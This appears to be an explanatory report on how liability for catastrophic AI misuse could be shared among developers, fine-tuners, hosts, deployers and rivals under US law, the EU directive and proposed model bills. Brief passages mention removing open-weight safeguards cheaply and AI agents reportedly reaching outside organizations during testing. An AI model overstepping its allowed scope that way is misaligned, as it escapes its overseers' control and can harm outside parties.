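# Collective liability in the AI supply chain and the deterrence of catastrophic misuse

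## The AI supply chain, catastrophic misuse and the ways to share liability

Collective liability makes several parties legally responsible for one harm. If a terrorist or criminal used an AI model in an attack, such rules would let the victims claim damages from the companies that trained the model, modified it and sold access to it and, under some proposals, from competitors that had no involvement. Whether these firms would start to monitor one another or just split the damages depends a good deal on who they are and how the law sets each firm's share.

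### From rented chips to a product

Few companies build an AI system alone. Researchers call the firms whose work goes into a system the AI supply chain, though Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) describe it as a network rather than a line. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, they started from 36 large model developers and used software to extract business relationships from some 13,000 public documents, identifying about 9,700 organizations. Their map omits private deals, so the real network is presumably denser.

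Composer 2 illustrates how the parts of the AI supply chain fit together. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, released the model in early 2026. Developing such a model starts with chips, which developers commonly rent from a compute provider, a firm such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that owns data centers and sells time on them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

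The developer in Cursor's case was the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which trained the underlying model, Kimi K2.5. Training means adjusting the billions of internal numbers, or weights, that determine how a model behaves. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, meaning that Moonshot published the weights and anyone can download, run and alter the model.

Cursor acted as a fine-tuner, a firm that trains an existing model further, when it built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, a Cursor vice president said that about a quarter of the computing went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor trained the successor, Composer 2.5, on practice tasks in a simulated copy of its own tool and rewarded it for code that was working, brief and elegant.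 Fireworks AI, which runs other firms' models on its servers, acted as distributor by supplying the commercial license for Kimi K2.5. Cursor was also the deployer, because it put the resulting model into its own product for programmers to use.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds one more party, the recipient, who feels the effects of a system but had no part in producing them. Victims of an attack are recipients. They have no contract with anyone in the chain, so their claims have to rest on tort law, which compensates people for wrongs outside any contract.

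Cursor did not mention Moonshot when it launched its new coding model, and the connection came out only because outsiders examined the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). The arrangement was licensed and lawful, but users still could not tell whose model they were using. Tracing a model's origin is even harder when there is no license to check. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, warns that people can download an open-weight model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products with no sign of its origin.

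The roles also overlap. Fireworks both hosts and fine-tunes models. *Introducing Ember-1* (Fireworks AI, 2026) presents a model that the company trained on top of Moonshot's later Kimi K3. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Microsoft (2026) describes an arrangement in which Moonshot develops the model, Fireworks runs it and Microsoft's Foundry platform handles deployment and governance. SpaceX's corporate group is now a compute provider, developer, fine-tuner and deployer. SpaceX develops the Grok models and rents its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic, a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

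Legislators have not agreed on how much of the AI supply chain to regulate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers, whereas California's failed SB 1047 would also have covered compute providers and auditors.

### Why damages seldom deter the attacker

Catastrophic misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass death, or damage on the scale of billions of dollars. This excludes accidents and cases where a model does harm nobody intended. Drafters with opposite aims have set similar thresholds for the scale of harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group that wants developers to pay more, sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage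 within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supports, SB 3444, would limit developers' liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill's threshold is 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property losses, and that building a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon with the help of AI also counts.

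The hacking of South Korean banks in September and October 2026 fell far below those thresholds, but it illustrates the difficulty. The breaches hit at least seven financial institutions and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The security firm CrowdStrike found that the attacker had combined ARTEX, a Chinese tool that autonomously probes networks for weaknesses, with models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and SpaceX, and had done some of this work inside Anthropic's Claude Code (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). The attacks therefore involved products from at least four companies. CrowdStrike could report little about the attacker except that the person apparently spoke Chinese and wanted money.

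Civil liability does little to deter attackers themselves, partly because victims cannot sue someone they cannot find. Even a known attacker can lose only what they own, so someone with $200,000 faces the same loss whether the attack does $1 million of damage or $10 billion. People who plan mass murder have generally already accepted the risk of prison or death, so a lawsuit is unlikely to stop them. Mackenzie Arnold concluded in a statement to the US Senate that liability is insufficient to deter those who know they are breaking the law. Thieves are perhaps more likely than terrorists to weigh the consequences, but they too have more to fear from arrest than from a lawsuit.

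The suppliers are easier to reach because they have addresses and assets. They also decide on many of the precautions that can keep an attacker from getting a working tool, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, training it to refuse certain requests, checking who the customers are, closing suspicious accounts and keeping the weights secret. Arnold expects developers and some deployers to have the most control over whether malicious actors get hold of powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute (2026) goes further, saying that developers have "exclusive control" over the choices that determine whether a model helps a terrorist build a bioweapon.

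That is roughly right for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. It is much less true of an open-weight model, whose safeguards other people can remove. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing them from one recent Zhipu model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The Korean case suggests a further limit, which is that an attacker who can move between suppliers may need only one of them to be careless. The care taken by the others then does little to prevent misuse, which is one reason to treat the firms as a group.

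### Who pays what

Under negligence, a firm owes damages only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, it owes damages for harm it caused, however careful it was. Suppose a developer tested its model thoroughly, vetted its customers and watched for suspicious requests, but an attacker still used the model to cause harm. The developer would owe nothing under negligence, but under strict liability it would owe damages if the victims could show that its model was a legal cause of their loss.

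The Future of Life Institute (2026), which argues for strict liability, calls proof of negligence an impossible burden when the relevant choices about design, training and safety are hidden inside a few laboratories. The burden is heavy but not impossible, because American courts can order a defendant to hand over its records.

The choice between negligence and strict liability determines whether a firm pays. The sharing rules that follow determine how much it pays when others are also responsible, and each can be combined with either negligence or strict liability.

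Suppose an attack does $10 billion of damage, the attacker has vanished, and a court holds the developer 50 percent responsible, the fine-tuner 30 percent and the deployer 20 percent. (A real court might also assign the attacker a share, which would shrink the others.) Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share, so the three owe $5 billion, $3 billion and $2 billion respectively. Under joint and several liability, the victims may collect the whole $10 billion from any one of the three, and will probably choose the richest. That firm then has a right of contribution, meaning that it can recover from the others whatever it paid above its own share. If all three can pay, each ends up paying the same amount as under several liability.

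The results diverge once somebody runs short of money. Say the developer is a young company that can raise only $1 billion of its $5 billion. Under several liability the victims simply go without the missing $4 billion. Under joint and several liability they can collect everything from the deployer, which gets $1 billion back from the developer and $3 billion from the fine-tuner and ends up $6 billion poorer, three times its share of the responsibility. (Some legal systems would spread the gap over both of the firms that can still pay.)

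Pooled liability extends liability to firms that were not involved in the case. A group of companies pays into a common fund or guarantees its members' debts. In one version, shared residual liability, rival firms pay the part of the damages that the responsible firm cannot. Two competing developers with no connection to the attack would then owe $2 billion each.

Final payments for the $10 billion attack, in billions of dollars:

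| Rule | Developer | Fine-tuner | Deployer | Two rival developers | Loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several, or joint and several with contribution, if all can pay | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Several, developer can pay only 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Joint and several, developer can pay only 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Several with shared residual liability, developer can pay only 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

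The neat percentages are the least realistic part of the example. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares a fine-tuned model to a blended soup rather than a Lego construction. Different combinations of base model and further training could have produced the same behavior, so nobody can determine each contributor's part from the behavior. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) raises the same problem for a chain in which one company supplies data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. This problem matters most under several liability, where the victims' recovery depends on the percentages from the start. Joint and several liability lets the victims collect first and leaves the firms to argue about shares afterwards.

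A harm that no one can divide in this way is legally indivisible. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, recommends joint and several liability when two or more careless deployers or users of generative AI have contributed to such a harm. A common worry is that under this rule jurors will find an innocent company at fault so that somebody solvent pays. The experiment suggests they are unlikely to, but the recommendation concerns unintentional acts, and jurors might be less restrained after a mass killing.

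A pool can compensate victims without dividing liability into percentages, and sometimes without proof of cause. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* reports that roughly 60 percent of the awards from the American fund for vaccine injuries come from settlements, which leave open whether the vaccine was to blame. The paper favors such funds for AI as a complement to fault-based liability. This approach is good for victims, but its benefit for safety is less clear, because a firm saves nothing by being careful if its payments into the fund do not vary with its conduct.

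### Suppliers, customers and rivals

Joint and several liability normally falls on firms that each contributed to the harm, and in AI these will often be one another's suppliers and customers. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), for instance, would make developers, distributors and deployers liable together for a defective model, but only where a firm's own acts or omissions were a sufficiently direct, or "proximate", cause of the harm. Shared residual liability instead falls on competitors. The two may look alike on a balance sheet, but they differ greatly in how much the paying firm can do about the risk.

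Contracts connect a supplier with its customers. A host like Fireworks can write safety conditions into a license, ask a fine-tuner for test results, turn down a suspicious client or cut off service, and the client can choose a supplier with better safeguards. Liability along the chain gives both of them a financial reason to use these existing powers. Two competing developers normally have no contract that lets either inspect the other's safeguards, and neither can switch off the other's model. They do know where the dangers lie, because they build such systems themselves. They also have some indirect influence through industry standards, warnings about new attacks, conditions for joining a common insurance pool and complaints to a regulator. But they tend to win customers when a competitor runs into trouble, which may make them less willing to help it.

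A firm's compute supplier can also be its competitor. Forlini reports that Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its competitors, investors and customers, and that its prospectus warns that these suppliers may learn things about its business that could shape their own strategies. A law that gave compute providers a reason to look closely at what their tenants are doing would therefore also encourage them to scrutinize a rival.

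Supporters of collective liability hope it will lead to peer monitoring, in which participants watch and discipline one another because they will have to pay for each other's failures. The opposite could also happen. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recalls an old warning about computerized societies, the "many hands" problem, in which blame shifts from one contributor to the next until no one bears it. Shared payment could make that worse through moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others bear part of the loss. Both effects could easily occur together, with a cloud company vetting its tenants more strictly while a developer takes less care because others will help pay for the damage. Which effect is stronger would show in ordinary business decisions long before any attack, such as whether a host that learns of a fine-tuner's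 weak safeguards drops the customer or renews the contract and buys more insurance.

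## When current law holds several firms liable for one attacker's harm

A host that keeps serving a careless fine-tuner has little to fear unless a court could later make it pay. Existing law can hold any firm in the AI supply chain liable, though some much more easily than others. In the United States, the usual claim is negligence. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

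To win against each firm they sue, the victims of an attack must show that the firm owed them a duty of care, that it took too little care, and that this failure caused their loss. They must also show that the failure was connected closely enough to the loss for the law to hold the firm responsible, despite the attacker's crime.

Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found little case law on who pays when an AI agent does damage or on how careful its maker has to be. Lawyers therefore argue from cases about guns, drugs and internet access. Even so, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI czar David Sacks both prefer existing liability law to new safety rules.

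### What the victims have to prove

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes the people at risk a duty of reasonable care, which can include keeping dangerous things away from criminals. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court recognized that whoever possesses anthrax must guard against its theft and use in a killing. A developer that poorly secured a dangerous model's weights would be in a similar position.

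Judges can also decide, as a matter of policy, that a whole class of businesses owes no such duty. For instance, they have ruled that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a driver's license. Compute providers probably have the best chance of a similar ruling, because they sell a general service to many customers, most of whom do nothing dangerous with it.

Negligence law also protects people against injury and property damage but only rarely against purely financial loss. If an attack shut down a payment network for a week, shops that lost sales would mostly have no claim, however careless the AI firms had been.

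Breach is easiest to prove against developers. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think a company could plausibly be liable for a computer worm that a criminal builds with its model if it released the model without carefully testing how people could misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Courts generally treat a departure from an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, and large developers have such practices. The article leaves fine-tuners and cloud companies to later work. A victim could argue that a fine-tuner should have retested the model after changing it, or that a deployer should have acted on warnings about a customer, but it is less clear what standard a court would apply to them, and hardly any standard exists yet for compute providers.

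A developer can also argue that someone else was careless. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a copy of its model to a university, which fine-tunes it badly for diagnosing rare diseases, harming a patient. He would hold the university liable, but not the developer unless it had some reason to suspect that the university would be careless. This gives suppliers a modest incentive to watch their customers. A developer that gave its model to a company known for removing safeguards would be far more likely to be held liable, while one that made ordinary checks and found nothing would probably not be.

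Victims might instead claim that the model was a defective product. American product liability covers every commercial seller in the chain of distribution, so victims would not have to show that each one was careless. The states have not settled whether software is a product, although a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Even if other courts agree, product liability covers only sales and similar commercial distribution, as Ramakrishnan points out. It would miss stolen weights and many free releases of open-weight models. It also fits poorly when the model worked as designed but staff failed to notice a suspicious customer. A company that supplies a sound component is normally not liable when another company builds it into a defective product, and the developer of a base model would surely raise this defense.

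To prove causation, the victims must first connect the attack to a particular model. A developer that serves its model from its own computers can keep records of what users asked for, but nobody keeps such records for a copy of an open-weight model on an attacker's own machine. Ramakrishnan notes that the riskier kind of release can therefore be harder to trace to its source. Negligence law partly offsets this difficulty, since a jury may decide that the release itself was careless.

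The victims must then show that the harm would not have happened without the firm's *carelessness*. A developer that skipped a round of safety tests will say that the tests might have missed the problem, or that the attacker would have used another model. When an attacker combines several companies' products, as in the South Korean bank breaches, each company can make a version of this argument. The argument is particularly useful to compute providers, because rented chips are much the same wherever they come from.

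Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for advanced AI, regards this second part as a serious obstacle because a model's inner workings are so hard to see. Ramakrishnan answers that judges often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may infer that the act caused it. This reasoning should help plaintiffs against a developer that skipped a test for bioweapons knowledge before someone used its model to make a bioweapon. It helps much less against a cloud company, because a court would first have to define what carelessness means for such a company.

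In rare cases, courts have gone further. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court ruled on claims by women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy. Because the women could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills, the court allowed them to recover from manufacturers in proportion to market share, so a firm could be liable for harm that a rival's pills had caused. But the manufacturers had all used the same formula, whereas AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, so a court might well refuse to apply this rule when the model used in an attack can't be identified.

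The last element is proximate cause. A deliberate crime by someone else used to be a strong defense, but van der Merwe and colleagues report that the modern trend is to excuse the earlier wrongdoer only if the crime was unforeseeable. AI developers would struggle to argue that, since many of them have publicly warned about such misuse. But foreseeability is a flexible idea, and some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for predictable shootings, so different states could reach different answers for the same AI model. The defense would be hardest for a deployer with direct warning signs about a particular customer and easiest for a compute provider that knew only how many chips a customer was renting.

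### Knowing help and the Supreme Court

A firm can also be liable for aiding someone else's wrong. Victims must then prove more about the firm's state of mind, and recent Supreme Court decisions have made such claims hard to win against companies that sell general services.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under the federal Antiterrorism Act. The act makes anyone who aids an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance" liable to injured Americans. The relatives argued that ISIS had used the platforms and that the companies had done little to stop it. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court unanimously held that liability requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong,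 tied to the attack itself, and that failing to remove bad users was too passive to qualify. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains that courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so weak proof of one requires stronger proof of the other.

The Court applied this test to an actual supply chain in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico had sued seven gun manufacturers and a distributor, alleging that they kept supplying dealers who sold to drug traffickers. A federal statute shields gun companies from most lawsuits, so Mexico invoked an exception by alleging that the manufacturers had aided the dealers' crimes. The Court ruled against Mexico unanimously. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*, whose author had signed a brief supporting Mexico, reports that the complaint failed partly because it identified no specific illegal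 sales and gave the Court little reason to believe that manufacturers followed the conduct of individual dealers "two levels down".

Chip owners and developers of open-weight models could make the same point about users several steps away. It would be less convincing from a developer or deployer that handles each request on its own servers, particularly if its staff had flagged an account and left it open.

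*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which the Court decided on March 25, 2026, suggests that even such warnings may not be enough in some fields. Record companies had repeatedly notified the internet provider Cox that particular subscribers were downloading music illegally. Cox kept many of them connected, and a jury awarded $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory liability for copyright infringement now requires intent, and that knowing some customers will break the law is not enough. A plaintiff can show intent only if the company encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

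Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to how far the majority had gone. Congress had offered internet providers protection from copyright suits if, among other things, they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. With the threat of liability mostly gone, she argued, providers have little reason to keep such policies. This is a prediction, and Cox's record before the ruling hardly shows that the old threat worked well. But cutting off repeat infringers is the kind of policing that supporters of collective liability want from AI firms.

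Both *Taamneh* and *Cox* interpret federal law on helping others commit wrongs. Neither decides whether a company was negligent under state law, which can hold it liable for its own carelessness even if it didn't know about the attack. *Cox* also applies only to copyright, where the Congressional Research Service expects it to protect AI companies whose users infringe. For catastrophic misuse, an aiding claim would be most useful against a firm that served criminals on purpose, such as a fine-tuner that removed a model's safeguards and advertised the result to hackers. Negligence is the more realistic threat for most other firms in the chain.

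### How states divide the damages

Once a jury has found more than one firm liable, how much each pays depends heavily on the state. A few states, including Massachusetts, keep full joint and several liability. Others have abolished it for most cases or kept it only for defendants above a certain share of the fault. In Texas a defendant generally can owe the full damages only if it is more than 50 percent responsible. In California defendants remain jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages, but each pays only its own share of noneconomic losses such as pain and grief. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose Restatements summarize the common law, found so little agreement in 2000 that its Restatement on apportionment set out five alternative systems.

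The attacker's share matters more than any of these differences among the firms. Suppose an attack causes $8 billion of economic loss and $2 billion of noneconomic loss. The jury assigns 70 percent of the responsibility to the attacker, 20 percent to the developer and 10 percent to the deployer. The attacker has vanished, but both firms can pay.

| State | Rule for these two firms | What the victims can collect |
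|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Each firm is liable for everything | $10 billion |
| California | Each is liable for all economic loss, but only its own share of the rest | $8.6 billion |
| Texas | Each is liable only for its own share | $3 billion |

Several liability therefore protects AI firms from having to pay the attacker's share of the damages, as well as the shares of insolvent firms. In Texas, the victims bear $7 billion of the loss because the attacker, who is most to blame, cannot be made to pay. A defendant there can ask the jury to assign a share of responsibility even to an unidentified criminal.

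Some courts do not let negligent defendants reduce what they owe by assigning part of the fault to a criminal. The Florida Supreme Court took this position in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a suit against businesses over a shooting in a store's parking lot. Florida's legislature changed the rule in 2023 for owners of property where a crime takes place. Similarly, under the 2000 Restatement, a defendant that is liable because it failed to protect someone against the specific risk of an intentional wrong must also cover the wrongdoer's share. This rule fits AI misuse fairly well, because the safeguards that a negligent developer left out exist to stop people like the attacker.

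Where juries divide fault between an attacker and a negligent defendant, their percentages are hard to predict. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California jury assigned 75 percent of the fault to a man who had attacked a customer outside a bar and 20 percent to the bar. In *Hutcherson v. City of Phoenix* (1998), an Arizona jury assigned 75 percent to the city, whose emergency operator had mishandled a call, and 25 percent to the killer. An attack with victims in many states would produce claims under many states' laws, so an AI company cannot predict its share of the damages.

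### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Many legal scholars would prefer strict liability for AI. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington says American courts are unlikely to adopt it if they see the technology as socially useful. Ramakrishnan thinks courts would be right not to adopt it, and several of his reasons concern misuse.

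Ramakrishnan starts with the benefits that developers do not collect. A model that teaches programming well will also teach a few thieves to break into digital wallets. A developer that had to pay for every such theft would make the model refuse many harmless requests, because it receives only a small part of what honest users gain. Some economists would solve this with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reason to refuse any particular request, and that no legislature is likely to subsidize each useful answer.

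A narrower rule might apply strict liability only to exceptionally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify, particularly in computer security, where attackers and defenders use the same skills to find flaws. He also expects such abilities to spread until they no longer look exceptional. Deciding seems easier for pathogens, because far fewer honest users need the ability to design them.

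His most surprising argument is that negligence can deter a firm better than strict liability when a catastrophe would bankrupt it. Under strict liability, such a firm loses the same amount after a catastrophe whether it was careful or reckless, while a negligence rule lets it avoid liability by being careful. He gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe and must choose among three safety programs. The expected payment below is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the developer's $5 billion.

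| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payment if liable | Total if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the basic program is the cheapest for the developer. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million on it, owe nothing after an attack, and come out $10 million ahead of the basic program. But negligence would not lead a firm that simply minimizes its expected costs to adopt the comprehensive program, although Ramakrishnan believes it would strongly encourage this. If courts demanded that program, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid a total of $60 million, and would do better to stay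 with the basic program and risk bankruptcy. Society should want the comprehensive program most, because it cuts the expected damage from $2 billion to $200 million. In his example, negligence improves on strict liability only for precautions that are cheap relative to what the firm can lose.

Weil's main objection to negligence is that it requires a missing precaution, so it doesn't cover a model that remains dangerous after every known precaution. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be negligent, and cites a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He is right in principle, but most AI models have far more good uses than that drug, so the question for a jury would be much less clear-cut.

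Ramakrishnan does not think liability is enough. In 2024 he suggested in the *Wall Street Journal* that direct regulation of AI might be premature and that tort law was the better tool. He now thinks there is an urgent need for independent checks on developers before any harm occurs, because dangerous abilities are emerging and because the fear of lawsuits can discourage a company from investigating its own risks. One of the statutory additions he floats would impose extra penalties, and personal liability for directors, when a catastrophe happens because a developer lacked a precaution that a comparable developer was already using. Each developer would then have a strong reason to study its rivals' safeguards, but would not have to pay for its rivals' failures.

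### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, a court may presume either one if the victim shows that it is likely.

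The directive gives victims several possible defendants:

- **Component makers** are liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if their component made it defective. A developer whose base model sits inside another company's application could fall into this group.
- **A company that substantially modifies a product** outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as a manufacturer. Roughly, the change must create or increase a risk that the original manufacturer had not foreseen. Training a model to ignore its safeguards could well qualify, although the company has a defense if the defect lies in a part it did not alter.
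- **A company that sells a product under its own name** also counts as a manufacturer, which covers many deployers. A business that merely uses a model in its own offices does not.
- **Importers** answer for products from outside the EU.

The rule on importers eases a problem that Tran (2026) describes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*. When a local company builds a medical chatbot on a foreign open model and the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's responsibility may be fairly clear, while the foreign developer's remains unsettled. The directive covers digital services that a product needs to function, if they are part of the product and under its manufacturer's control, but it is an open question whether computing power rented from a compute provider fits that description.

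Firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and national law governs recourse among them. However, a manufacturer that has waived its right of recourse by contract cannot recover from a very small or small company that made a defective software component.

The directive is also stricter than most American states about letting a firm shift liability to the attacker. It does not reduce a firm's liability to the victim when someone else's act contributed to the damage, and its preamble gives the example of a third party who exploits a security weakness. Under this rule, the $7 billion Texas discount in the earlier example would disappear. The victims would still have to show a defect, and an AI model is not defective merely because a criminal found it useful. Whether it is defective would depend largely on whether the public is entitled to expect it to refuse the attacker's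 request, which no court has yet decided.

Open-source software falls outside the directive if its makers develop or supply it outside commercial activity. If a company then builds it into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteers who wrote the software, is liable for the software's defects. Publishing a model's weights does not by itself exempt the developer. A developer such as Moonshot, whose open-weight model also reached Cursor through a paid commercial license, would have difficulty arguing that the release had nothing to do with its business.

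The directive's largest gap is in the losses it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data they never use professionally. Families could sue after a biological attack, but a hospital or electricity company could not use the directive to recover its losses from a cyberattack. It would have to rely on ordinary national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

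The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the system did. It would have applied to users of AI as well as manufacturers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

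Incidents in 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly reached outside organizations during testing, revived the subject. Product liability fits such cases poorly because a model still in testing may never have been placed on the market. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute named Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament pointing to gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintained at a Dublin summit in October that the existing AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Act lets regulators fine a company, but it gives the company's victims no right to damages.

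## Collective liability rules proposed for AI

Under the laws described so far, courts apply rules written for other products to decide which firms must pay damages for an attack. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and legislators put forward several rules meant for AI, all of which are still proposals. Some would make it easier to hold many firms liable together, and others would protect developers from such claims.

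### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute published two model bills in July 2026, which any state legislature can adopt and amend. The stricter one, the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (ARCH Act), applies only above the thresholds of death, injury and damage given earlier. It classes developing frontier models (roughly, the most capable general-purpose models) as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that also includes blasting with explosives. Liability would be strict, and victims would not have to prove a defect.

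Every frontier developer in the model's "chain of development" would be jointly and severally liable. The chain includes the developer of the base model, any later frontier developer that substantially fine-tuned it, and any that released the weights. If these developers brought contribution claims against each other, the court would set each developer's share based on how much it had contributed to the model's capabilities and to the setup in which the model did harm, and on how close its work was to that harm.

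The chain also covers distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. If a competitor copied Claude's abilities in this way without permission, Anthropic would arguably be in the chain for the competitor's model. Its best defense would be that its role was too remote, because the bill excludes anyone whom no reasonable jury could consider a proximate cause.

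Most fine-tuners would fall outside the Act. To count as a frontier developer, a company must both control a frontier model and have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The draft puts this figure in brackets for each state to settle. Someone who spends a few thousand dollars stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model would fall far below that threshold.

A company like Cursor is harder to classify. About three quarters of the computing for Composer 2 went into Cursor's own training. If a model built in those proportions took 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in total, the fine-tuner would have used 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the base developer 0.4 × 10²⁶. The fine-tuner would then be a frontier developer, and the base developer would not be unless it had trained something larger. The draft refers to the "aggregate" computing of a training run but does not specify whether a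 fine-tuner must count the base developer's computing. If it must, even a day of fine-tuning a very large model could make a company a frontier developer.

The definition also covers companies under common control with a frontier developer, if that control includes day-to-day authority over building or releasing models. If SpaceX crossed the threshold with Grok, its purchase of Cursor may have brought Cursor under the Act, depending on who now runs Cursor's model training.

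A frontier developer that publishes weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those involving modified copies. It is unclear whether the drafters meant the five years to limit the Act's general rule, which has no such cutoff.

The Act exempts independent deployers, distributors, toolmakers, compute providers, universities and ordinary users, although victims could still sue them under existing law. A compute provider would lose the exemption if it directed or materially shaped the model's development or release. The Institute would spare deployers because, it argues, they have little ability to test or safeguard a model that someone else built. This is true of a model's hidden abilities, but deployers can often see more of what their customers do than the developer can, and the Act gives them no new incentive to monitor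 it.

These exemptions make the ARCH Act less collective than its wording suggests. It makes companies jointly liable only where one frontier developer builds on the work of another. If a single frontier developer trained the model and everyone else in the supply chain is small or exempt, that developer alone is liable under the Act. Suppose that developer can raise only $1 billion after the $10 billion attack described earlier. The victims would collect $1 billion under the Act, and to get any of the other $9 billion they would have to prove negligence or a defect against the fine-tuner or the deployer.

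The draft also has a gap on deliberate misuse. It would bar a developer from arguing in its defense that the model acted on its own, but it has no similar rule for criminals who use the model. A developer could therefore still argue that the attacker, not the model, caused the catastrophe. The Institute is plainly concerned about terrorists, and a legislature could close the gap by adding one sentence.

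### The Frontier AI Product Liability Act

The Future of Life Institute's other model bill covers many more companies, but only when the model is defective. It has no catastrophe threshold, so it would apply to an injury to one person as well as to an epidemic. It makes developers, deployers and distributors jointly liable. Distributors include companies that host, license or resell a model or fine-tune it for resale, which would cover Fireworks. A deployer is anyone who uses a model or makes it available, even for their own purposes.

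Read literally, that definition makes the attacker a deployer. The victims could then collect the attacker's share of the damages from the companies, as they could under the European directive.

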